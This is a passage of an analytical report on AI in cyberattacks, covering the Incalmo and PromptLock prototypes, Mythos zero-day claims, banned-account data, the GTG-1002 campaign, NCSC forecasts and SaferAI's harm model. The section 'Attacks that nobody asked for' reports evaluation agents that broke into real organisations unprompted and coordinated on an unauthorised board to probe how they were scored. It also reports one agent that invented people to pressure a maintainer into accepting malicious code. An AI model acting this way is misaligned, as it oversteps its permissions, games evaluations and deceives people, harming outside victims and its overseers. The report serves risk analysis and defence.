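The first two rows used the same model, so the difference came from elicitation. Smaller models with Incalmo also did better than larger ones without it.

The 37 successes should be credited to the model and Incalmo's prewritten parts together, though. When Singer and colleagues replaced all those parts with agents run by an older model, Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one part at a time, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which part it was. The lower bound therefore applies to a model together with this software. Attackers can get both, because the researchers published Incalmo's code, partly so that defenders could test their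 own networks with it. A threat model should count the software as part of the attacker's access to AI.

The reliability evidence is better than in most demonstrations, though "37 of 40" again counts a network as a success if at least one of its five runs succeeded. All five runs succeeded on 28 networks, and between one and four succeeded on each of nine others, so between about 75 and 88 per cent of all 200 runs succeeded. Even five successes in five runs on one network are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent.

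Successful attacks also varied in how much they captured. Incalmo captured everything of value on only nine of the 40 networks, and at least half on 21. In some runs the model took one valuable asset and stopped. The count of 37 successes overstates the danger from a thief who needs one particular file, but a ransomware group might need only one important server.

How well the attack software would work on other networks is harder to judge. The test networks varied in layout and in the number of steps an attack required, and the model had not seen them before. But the same team designed both the networks and the software, which relied largely on a library of known weaknesses. The engineering firm keeps most of its programs up to date, so the library might contain nothing that works there.

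Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. The roughly 8,000 lines of supporting code cost far more to write, but an attacker who downloads the code doesn't pay for that work. For some models, access was a bigger obstacle than cost. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 because safeguards on the public service stopped it from carrying out attacks. Recording that as zero successes would wrongly imply that the model lacked the skill.

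This kind of support may matter less as models improve. By December 2026, the two Astra models were building their own tools on AISI's Zero Energy range.

### The New York University ransomware prototype

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered ransomware that used a language model to write its attack code on the victim's machine. ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named the ransomware PromptLock.

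The files came from researchers at New York University. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had uploaded their prototype during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews wrote that ESET mistook it for working ransomware made by malicious actors. CyberScoop wrote that ESET claimed to have discovered it "in the wild", meaning in circulation outside a laboratory.

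ESET's statements were more careful. Its August announcement already described PromptLock as a proof of concept, and ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) said that nobody had spotted it in actual attacks. According to CyberScoop, ESET also said at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. After the researchers came forward, ESET added an update on 3 September but continued to call the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description may be right about the code, but readers could easily take it to mean that criminals had used it in an attack.

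A file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that somebody uploaded it. To show that real attackers had used it, an analyst would need a victim, or at least traces of the program on a machine whose owner didn't want it there. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classes the prototype as a hazard because it had caused no harm. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* noted that criminals were already using AI in other extortion attacks, but this prototype was not evidence of that.

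The prototype covered only the end of an attack. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker already had a foothold on the machine and that the machine could reach a language model. They left out gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines, evading security software and negotiating the ransom. Within those limits, and without human help, the program examined the machine, chose files, stole, encrypted or destroyed them, and wrote a ransom note.

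The proof of concept tested two open-weight OpenAI models on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller, each with ten sensitive files planted among harmless ones. On average, the larger model identified 69 per cent of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63 per cent. On the controller, they identified only 48 and 38 per cent, perhaps because files important to a machine's operation are harder to recognise than files important to a person. The models then carried out the chosen action on 96 and 90 per cent of the files they had selected. iTnews reported that the models had flagged 63 to 96 per cent of sensitive files, which mixes the rate for identifying files with the rate for acting on them.

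The smaller model also made mistakes that would matter to a criminal. It wrote correct encryption code in only one of the eight runs where encryption went ahead. Most of the errors were simple, and the attacker could allow for them when restoring the files. In rare cases, though, an error could weaken the encryption or make the files unrecoverable, and victims have less reason to pay a group that can't restore their files.

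Raz and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.70 per run, based on the price of OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran the attack on open-weight models instead, partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware. An attacker who ran the model himself would pay no fee per run but would have to buy or rent hardware. Neither cost includes getting into the victim's machine, which may be most of the expense.

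There was also little evidence about whether defenders would detect the program. In one closely monitored run on the server, it caused little of the unusual activity that defenders use to recognise ordinary ransomware. The researchers concluded that such attacks could go unnoticed, but no security team was looking for this one. The program also has to keep contacting a language model, and Raz and colleagues suggested that defenders could restrict or inspect those connections.

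The hardest step for the five criminals was gaining administrator control, which the prototype doesn't attempt. They already know how to encrypt files. The demonstration would change a threat model more if attackers were limited mainly by the time it takes to go through each victim's files, as Carlini and colleagues argued for some kinds of crime.

### Mythos Preview and the smaller models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, in every major operating system and web browser. This claim is much broader than the earlier result from Fang and colleagues, who tested 15 known flaws. If it is correct, it is strong evidence of generality.

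At the time, outsiders could check very few of the flaws, because Anthropic withheld details of the more than 99 per cent that the software's makers had not yet fixed. Withholding them was responsible, and it also suited a company with a product to promote. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of at least one withheld finding. Once the details are public, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

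Artificial Intelligence Pulse also wrote that human reviewers agreed with the model's rating of a flaw's severity in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The confidence interval is about 84 to 93 per cent, so the sample is large enough to be useful. But we can expect the same rate in the unreviewed reports only if Anthropic chose the 198 more or less at random.

To estimate a model's reliability from a count of its discoveries, an analyst would also need to know how many runs it made and how many of its reports were false. Counts are hard to compare between models for similar reasons. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) contrasted the new model's output with about 500 zero-days found by Opus 4.6, but part of the difference could come from a longer or better-funded search.

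Logan Graham of Anthropic described Mythos Preview to Axios as "extremely autonomous". SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that the model needed no human help after an initial prompt, but people still chose the software, prepared the test environment and checked the results. The model could exploit only some of the flaws it found. Artificial Intelligence Pulse mentioned one in software for running virtual machines that Mythos Preview could not turn into a working exploit.

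The security company AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws, questioned how special Claude Mythos was. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* accepted that results of this kind were real. AISLE then gave small, cheap open-weight models the isolated code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured prominently. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that two studies had reproduced most of Anthropic's published analyses with small open models.

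Critics replied that AISLE had made the task much easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* pointed out that the small models had received detailed context, including hints about the flaw and which code to examine. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to looking for a needle between two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack.

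Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, one of which contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that a small model recognises the flaw 90 per cent of the time when it examines that section, but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound sections. If it examines the whole program, it will probably find the flaw, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms. At an hour per report, checking them all would take one person about three months of full-time work. Eight detections out of eight on flawed code can't reveal this problem, because testers must also give the models sound code to measure false alarms.

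The objection doesn't prove that small models would fail on a whole program, since they weren't tested on one. Supporting software might divide up the code and filter out false alarms, much as Incalmo made up for the weaknesses of its models. Replying to comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE distinguished the small-model experiments from his company's full system. He claimed that the full system had matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in hardened software, and cited public vulnerability records. Fort, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the answer, but other people can check those records.

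Neither company's results show that an attack would succeed against defenders. An attacker can search code on their own computer without alerting the victim, but using the resulting exploit might set off an alarm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so its discoveries were not evidence of criminal use.

Which experiment is more relevant depends on whether the attacker knows where to look. A state looking for an unknown flaw has to search all the code, so AISLE's small-model test is weak evidence of how much such models would help. But once developers publish a fix for open-source software, the changed code shows roughly where the flaw was. Criminals targeting firms that install updates late would then have much of the help that AISLE gave its models. They would still have to turn the flaw into a working attack, but they might not need Mythos Preview to understand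 it.

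## Checking threat models against real attacks and incidents

Tests and demonstrations don't show whether criminals or states actually use AI, so analysts also have to check threat models against real attacks. Suppose investigators found that a group like the five criminals had used a commercial model to gain administrator control of an engineering firm. That case would confirm the parts of the threat model which say that such attackers exist, that they can get the AI, that they use it at that step, and that it can work against a real target. It would not show how common such attacks are or what the AI added, because the group might have got in without it a week later. To estimate uplift, investigators would need to know what would have happened without AI, which they can rarely learn from one attack.

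Each observer also sees only part of what happens.

| Observer | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | What its own users ask for and what its model does | Other companies' models, open-weight models, accounts that raise no suspicion, and often how the attack ended |
| Victim or security company | Traces on the victim's machines | Whether a person or an AI chose the commands, and attacks that nobody noticed |
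| Government agency | Reports from many victims, and secret intelligence | Attacks that victims kept to themselves |

Victims often don't report attacks because they want to protect their reputation, which makes trends hard to interpret. If an agency receives 1,000 reports one year and 1,200 the next, attacks may have risen by a fifth, or the share of victims who report may have risen from 50 to 60 per cent while the number of attacks stayed the same.

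A developer's records can prove that some attackers use its model, but not that other attackers work without AI. If the five criminals switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, they would no longer appear in any developer's figures, even though they were still using AI as before.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts with too little detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK entries. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 ATT&CK tactics, the broad aims that techniques serve.

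| What attackers used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any method | 84% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Gaining higher privileges and causing the final damage | 22.5% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

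Most of these attackers used AI to prepare for an attack, and far fewer used it once they were inside a network. Gaining administrator control, the five criminals' hardest step, was among the less common uses. We can't tell from this whether AI is good at that step, because attackers may not need help there, may not trust an AI on a live network, or may have tried it and given up.

The sample may also understate activity inside networks, because commands for moving around a network can look like a system administrator's ordinary work, whereas a single request for malware reveals the user's intent. Models almost always answered Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral requests, which shows how little an attacker inside a network has to reveal.

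Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 on the actual or potential consequences. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. The mix of activities changed less. Searches for user accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while tool development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent.

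If the accounts were split about evenly between the two halves, chance alone is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 22 percentage points. A change in which attackers Anthropic catches could explain some of it, as Guru and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a service to prepare attacks and 100 use it inside networks, and the developer catches a tenth of each group. Attackers working inside networks then make up 10 of the 110 banned accounts, or 9 per cent. If the developer gets better at recognising activity inside networks and catches 30 of those attackers instead of 10, their share rises to 23 per cent, although no attacker has done anything differently.

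For the same reason, the study gives little support to its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. It compared shares of a selected group of accounts, and a share can rise even when the number falls.

Attackers' skill and range of techniques were only weakly related to their risk scores, although security analysts usually use both to judge how dangerous an attacker is. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that five years ago might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group.

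An attacker who asks a model about 16 techniques may not have carried them out, and the study gives no success rate. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill from their requests and tool use, although leaving out that grade hardly changed the ranking of accounts. The sample probably also weakens the correlations because it excludes people too harmless to ban and attackers too careful to catch, and a correlation usually shrinks when both ends of the range are missing.

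Moving between machines inside a network was the strongest sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that difference may come from the score's design, since a user already inside somebody's network tends to get more points for intent and consequences. Threat modellers still have reason to treat this activity as a warning sign, even if few attackers have reached that stage.

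The shift towards using AI for work inside networks can't confirm or refute SaferAI's forecast of where uplift is largest, because SaferAI estimated how much AI improves an attacker's chances, while Guru and colleagues recorded what attackers used it for. AI can help most with a task that fewer attackers use it for. For example, if AI raises the chance of success by one percentage point for 500 attackers who want malware, five more succeed. If it raises the chance by 40 points for 50 attackers who want to move through a network, 20 more succeed.

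### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic claimed that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in for only about four to six important decisions in each operation.

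Guru and colleagues later described the division of labour in more detail. The operators connected Claude Code to existing open-source hacking tools and gave it strategic direction. The AI then surveyed the victims' internet-facing systems, broke into a web server, collected keys and passwords, and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. It also packaged tens of thousands of internal records, and a person directed the final download.

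According to Anthropic's original report, the AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Trying an invented password on a live system could also alert the victim.

Some outside researchers told Ars Technica that they doubted the AI had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, and compared its contribution to that of automated hacking tools that have existed for decades. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that security companies usually release so that other organisations can check their own systems. Anthropic also first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

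The correction weakens the argument from speed. Several requests per second is faster than a person can type, but so is ordinary scanning software. The complaint about missing traces is also fair, because without them the account depends on records that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic is best placed to know what its model did, and it also sells AI for cyber defence. But the critics didn't show that the attack was invented or that people did most of the work.

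Even if the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is accurate, it can be misread as a measure of how much the AI controlled the operation. Suppose an operation consists of 300 actions, and a person makes only the five decisions about whom to attack, when to go further and what to take. The AI has then carried out more than 98 per cent of the actions, even though the person directed the espionage. GTG-1002 is good evidence that an attacker can hand over long stretches of an operation to an AI, but not that an AI can run a spying campaign without experienced people in charge.

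The case also revealed a gap in ATT&CK, which has no entry for an AI that runs several stages of an attack by itself, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human involvement. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attributed the difference in risk to the software around the model, which let the AI link one stage to the next. They proposed new categories that cut across ATT&CK's existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

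A stolen password leaves much the same trace whether a person or an AI uses it, so victims may be unable to fill in the new categories without the AI developer's records. Threat modellers can still record the missing facts next to the list of techniques: who chose each step, how long the AI ran without supervision, and how many targets it attacked at once. The number of simultaneous targets would be the most useful of these for GovAI's analysis of the power grid.

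Other observers have since reported similar cases. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The article doesn't report how many attacks succeeded or how much the agents did. It also mentions LameHug, malware that used a language model to generate its commands. Ukrainian authorities linked LameHug to the Russian group APT28, which provides evidence of real use that was missing for the New York University prototype.

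### The British assessment of November 2026

A government agency can compare attacks on many victims by attackers who use different AI systems. On 3 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of current trends with projections to 2028, alongside its annual review. The NCSC bases such assessments on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so it may know about cases that no company has published. However, outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

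The agency mainly concludes that AI lets attackers do familiar things faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit far more of the weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. He said the rise would not come "because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*).

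The figures in the annual review fit that judgement. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways:

- an attack on a program that faces the internet;
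- phishing;
- misuse of a genuine account;
- an attack on a service for remote access.

These figures don't show how much AI contributed to the incidents. An attack through an unpatched server goes into the same category whether an AI found the server in a minute or a person found it in a week. The figures are evidence against a wave of new kinds of attack, but AI could have helped in almost all of the incidents or almost none.

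The NCSC has reached much the same conclusion before. In its January 2024 assessment, it expected the threat up to 2025 to come from attackers evolving and enhancing existing techniques. In May 2025, it judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The conclusion has held up well even though AI systems improved enormously between the first assessment and the latest. But it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any attack can count as an enhanced version of an older one.

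The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, says only that AI-powered malware will "likely" be used in such an attack. The difference matters because British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent and "likely" for roughly 55 to 75 per cent.

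A single incident would make the ransomware forecast come true, even if the AI contributed little and the attack would have worked without it. The forecast is therefore much weaker evidence of uplift than its probability suggests. A forecast from Horne's lecture is closer to a claim about scale. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted the lecture, reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. It would take many attacks for that forecast to come true, but someone would still have to decide how many are enough.

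Real attacks also help analysts check the baseline. The UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, according to The Next Web. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. The attempt supports the claim in several threat models that states are willing to attack a power grid in peacetime. But GovAI's scenario involves 100 million people, 200 times as many, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether anyone could cause a blackout on that scale.

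Four weeks after the assessment, on the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC took a more urgent tone. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026) says that the progress of the best models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. This is consistent with the November assessment, because AI can become far more capable and still use familiar methods. But an organisation that read "existing techniques" as a reason to wait would have misunderstood the assessment.

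### Attacks that nobody asked for

Every attacker described so far has been a person or group that wanted to do harm. But in July 2026, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that a swarm of its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

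METR and Redwood Research both investigated the breach. METR reported in August that the evaluation had involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI later stopped some of its training for two weeks.

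Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. According to the Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

AISI had its own incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

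Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one came from the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). Neither rate is a reliable estimate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI noted that this mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed.

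AISI couldn't tell for certain when the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. This matters for a threat model because the risk is mostly confined to testing if agents do this only when they think everything is part of an exercise. If they know the people are real and carry on, the risk could arise wherever somebody gives a capable agent a difficult task and an internet connection.

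In September, AISI reported results from a fully simulated environment, which let testers study agents' behaviour without endangering anyone. The agents had the chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people install. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets lay outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

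AISI counted completed attacks, so GPT-6 Astra's rate could be more than four times the older model's because it tried more often, because more of its attempts succeeded, or both. A threat model needs separate figures for how often a model attempts an attack and how often those attempts succeed, because a developer might reduce the attempts with better training, while the share that succeed will probably rise as models improve.

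These incidents don't fit a misuse model well. It starts by asking who wants to attack whom, and here nobody did. An estimate of how many criminals are willing to attack is no use, and nor is the fear of retaliation that restrains states. The baseline is also different, since without the AI there would have been no attack at all, rather than a slower one. A simple model of unintended attacks would instead start from how often people run such agents:

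expected harmful incidents = number of runs × chance that a run attacks something outside its task × chance that the attack does harm

In AISI's exercise, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, went outside the task. If a company carried out 10,000 runs a year under the same conditions, and one unauthorised attempt in a hundred did harm, it would cause about eight harmful incidents a year. Both of these assumptions are invented, and few companies would run agents with open internet access and no filters. But even a small rate of harm can matter when a developer carries out thousands of runs.

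The precautions differ too. A provider can stop the five criminals by refusing their requests or closing their account, but neither measure restrains an agent that the provider runs itself. Safety then depends on network controls, real-time monitoring, and tasks that the agents can solve within the rules. AISI is introducing all three. Its monitoring had detected the July activity only afterwards, from unusual traffic leaving its systems.

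Holding back a model doesn't remove this risk either. In a threat model for misuse, a restricted release gives defenders months to prepare before criminals get similar abilities. But a developer's own agents have those abilities as soon as training and testing begin, and the conditions that produce the best test results, such as disabled filters and internet access, also make an unintended attack more dangerous. The British government has begun to treat this as a separate problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, it has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to AI agents nobody controls.

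## Estimating harm from test results

To estimate how much harm AI adds to cybercrime, analysts turn a threat model into a risk model by putting a number on each part. The usual formula is

expected annual harm = attackers × yearly attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The result is an average, so the harm in any one year could be much higher or lower.

Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. There are then 50 successes a year, and the expected annual harm is $50 million. Suppose that with AI, 120 attackers each make 15 attempts a year, 8 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1.1 million. The expected annual harm is then $158.4 million, or 3.17 times the baseline.

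| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplies harm by | Harm if only this factor changed | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | $60 million | 16% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | $75 million | 35% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | $80 million | 41% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 | $55 million | 8% |

The harm more than triples, even though no single factor doubles. Changing the factors one at a time adds $10 million, $25 million, $30 million and $5 million, a total of $70 million out of the $108.4 million rise. The other $38.4 million appears only when the factors change together, because the extra attackers also make extra attempts, which succeed more often. The last column divides the whole rise among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, which add up to the logarithm of the overall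 multiplier.

Most capability tests provide evidence about the chance of success. An analyst who updated only that factor would expect $80 million of harm, about half the full figure.

### A baseline for ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, applies this formula to nine scenarios, starting with a baseline for each. In its ransomware scenario for small companies, groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom.

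To count the attackers, the team started with affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using a larger operator's ransomware. It assumed that there were 700 affiliates worldwide, 200 of them ten-person groups. It estimated that 40 per cent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten.

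The team estimated 150 attempts a year from the working hours of a ten-person group, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay motivated. It chose 200.

For the chance of success, it multiplied estimates for nine steps:

0.60 (getting in) × 0.50 (running their own code) × 0.70 (gaining higher privileges) × 0.85 (exploring the network) × 0.65 (moving through it) × 0.90 (collecting data) × 0.90 (staying in contact with their software) × 0.85 (sending the data out) × 0.80 (encrypting files) = 0.064

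| Factor | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that all nine steps work | 6.4% | – |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 6.4 per cent chance of success and causes about $0.8 million in damage when it succeeds, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

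None of the nine steps has a chance below 50 per cent, so AI that made any one of them certain could at most double the number of successful attacks. In the invented attack on the engineering firm, the main obstacle was gaining administrator control, which had a 10 per cent chance. If SaferAI's estimates are right, attacks on small companies usually fail because many fairly easy steps all have to work, and AI would have to help with several of them to make a large difference.

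To check its estimate of ransom income per person, SaferAI multiplied it by the roughly 3,000 people it thought worked as affiliates. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the company Chainalysis counted for 2024. The check supports the per-person estimate, but it doesn't test the number of groups in the scenario or the recovery costs, which make up about 80 per cent of the damage.

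The estimate of attempts is less reliable. Two of the three methods assumed a 10 per cent chance of success, but multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives 6.4 per cent. With the lower figure, those methods would give about 550 and 625 attempts instead of 350 and 400. Most records of past successes are also ambiguous because they give the number per affiliate. The team took "affiliate" to mean one person here, but a whole group when it counted the attackers. If the records refer to groups, each group succeeds about three to six times a year, not the 13 times that the baseline implies.

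The baseline also counts an attack as harmless unless every step works. But a firm still has to recover if criminals encrypt its files without first stealing any data. If encryption is just as likely to succeed without the theft, about 8.4 per cent of attempts would end with encrypted files, nearly a third more than the baseline counts. The team acknowledged that treating each step as a complete success or failure leaves out cases like this.

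### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

SaferAI arranged the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values and arrows show which quantities affect others. Arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the attack steps and the damage, so a higher score can change every factor.

The network also accounts for dependence between attack steps, because experts estimated each step's chance of success on the assumption that the previous step had worked. In the earlier example of careless and careful firms, two steps each worked half the time on average, but both worked in 41 per cent of attacks. An expert who knew this would give the second step an 82 per cent chance once the first had succeeded, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41 per cent. The steps therefore don't have to be independent,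 as long as experts remember to assume that the previous step worked.

The team considered about two dozen security benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each. In BountyBench, the AI has to find, exploit or repair real flaws that people had reported to software makers for a reward.

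Each factor depends on just one benchmark. The team used BountyBench for getting into the network and for the number of attackers, which is fairly easy to justify. It used Cybench for the size of the ransom, reasoning that some Cybench tasks involve cryptography and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. But the team thought ransom size probably had little to do with either benchmark.

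The team made another approximation to turn a score into a level of ability. The best BountyBench system at the time, OpenAI's Codex with the o3-high model, had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's list of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical AI whose skills followed the difficulty ranking more neatly than any real system's would.

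The team used the scores available in October 2025. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, up from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024. Codex had solved five BountyBench tasks, or 12.5 per cent, with three tries at each. The BountyBench leaderboard had no results for newer models, so the team thought it was probably underestimating what the best AI could do even then.

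Models have since become far more capable. Mythos Preview did well enough on AISI's expert-level puzzles that it would probably solve most of Cybench. The results for SaferAI's second setting, a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks, are therefore likely to be more relevant for 2026. But that setting is the top of the scale. If Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra could both solve every task, the risk model would estimate the same harm for each, even though Astra can take over much better-defended networks. The team has said it is working on adding cyber ranges, records of how AI agents behave, and reports of real incidents.

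### Nine experts and five simulated ones

There is no direct data on how a benchmark score changes an attacker's chances, so SaferAI ran a Delphi study with cybersecurity specialists. It approached 43, and nine took part. They considered only the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. A typical question was how likely the attackers would be to get into the network if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

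The experts gave a best guess for each factor at each of five difficulty levels, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors, each expert answered 50 such questions. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and estimated the values again.

Much of the disagreement was about whether technical skill is what limits these criminals. Some experts pointed out that becoming an affiliate depends on money and contacts. For example, the ransomware operation LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without an operator by using old ransomware whose code is public. Experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some argued that AI could take over the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want to attack more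 often and draw attention to themselves.

The experts also disagreed about which groups would benefit. AI might help weaker groups but add little for stronger ones, which would still raise the average chance of success. But if a few strong groups carry out most of the attacks, the effect on total harm would be smaller. The formula uses a single figure for all the groups, so the experts had to account for these differences using their own judgment.

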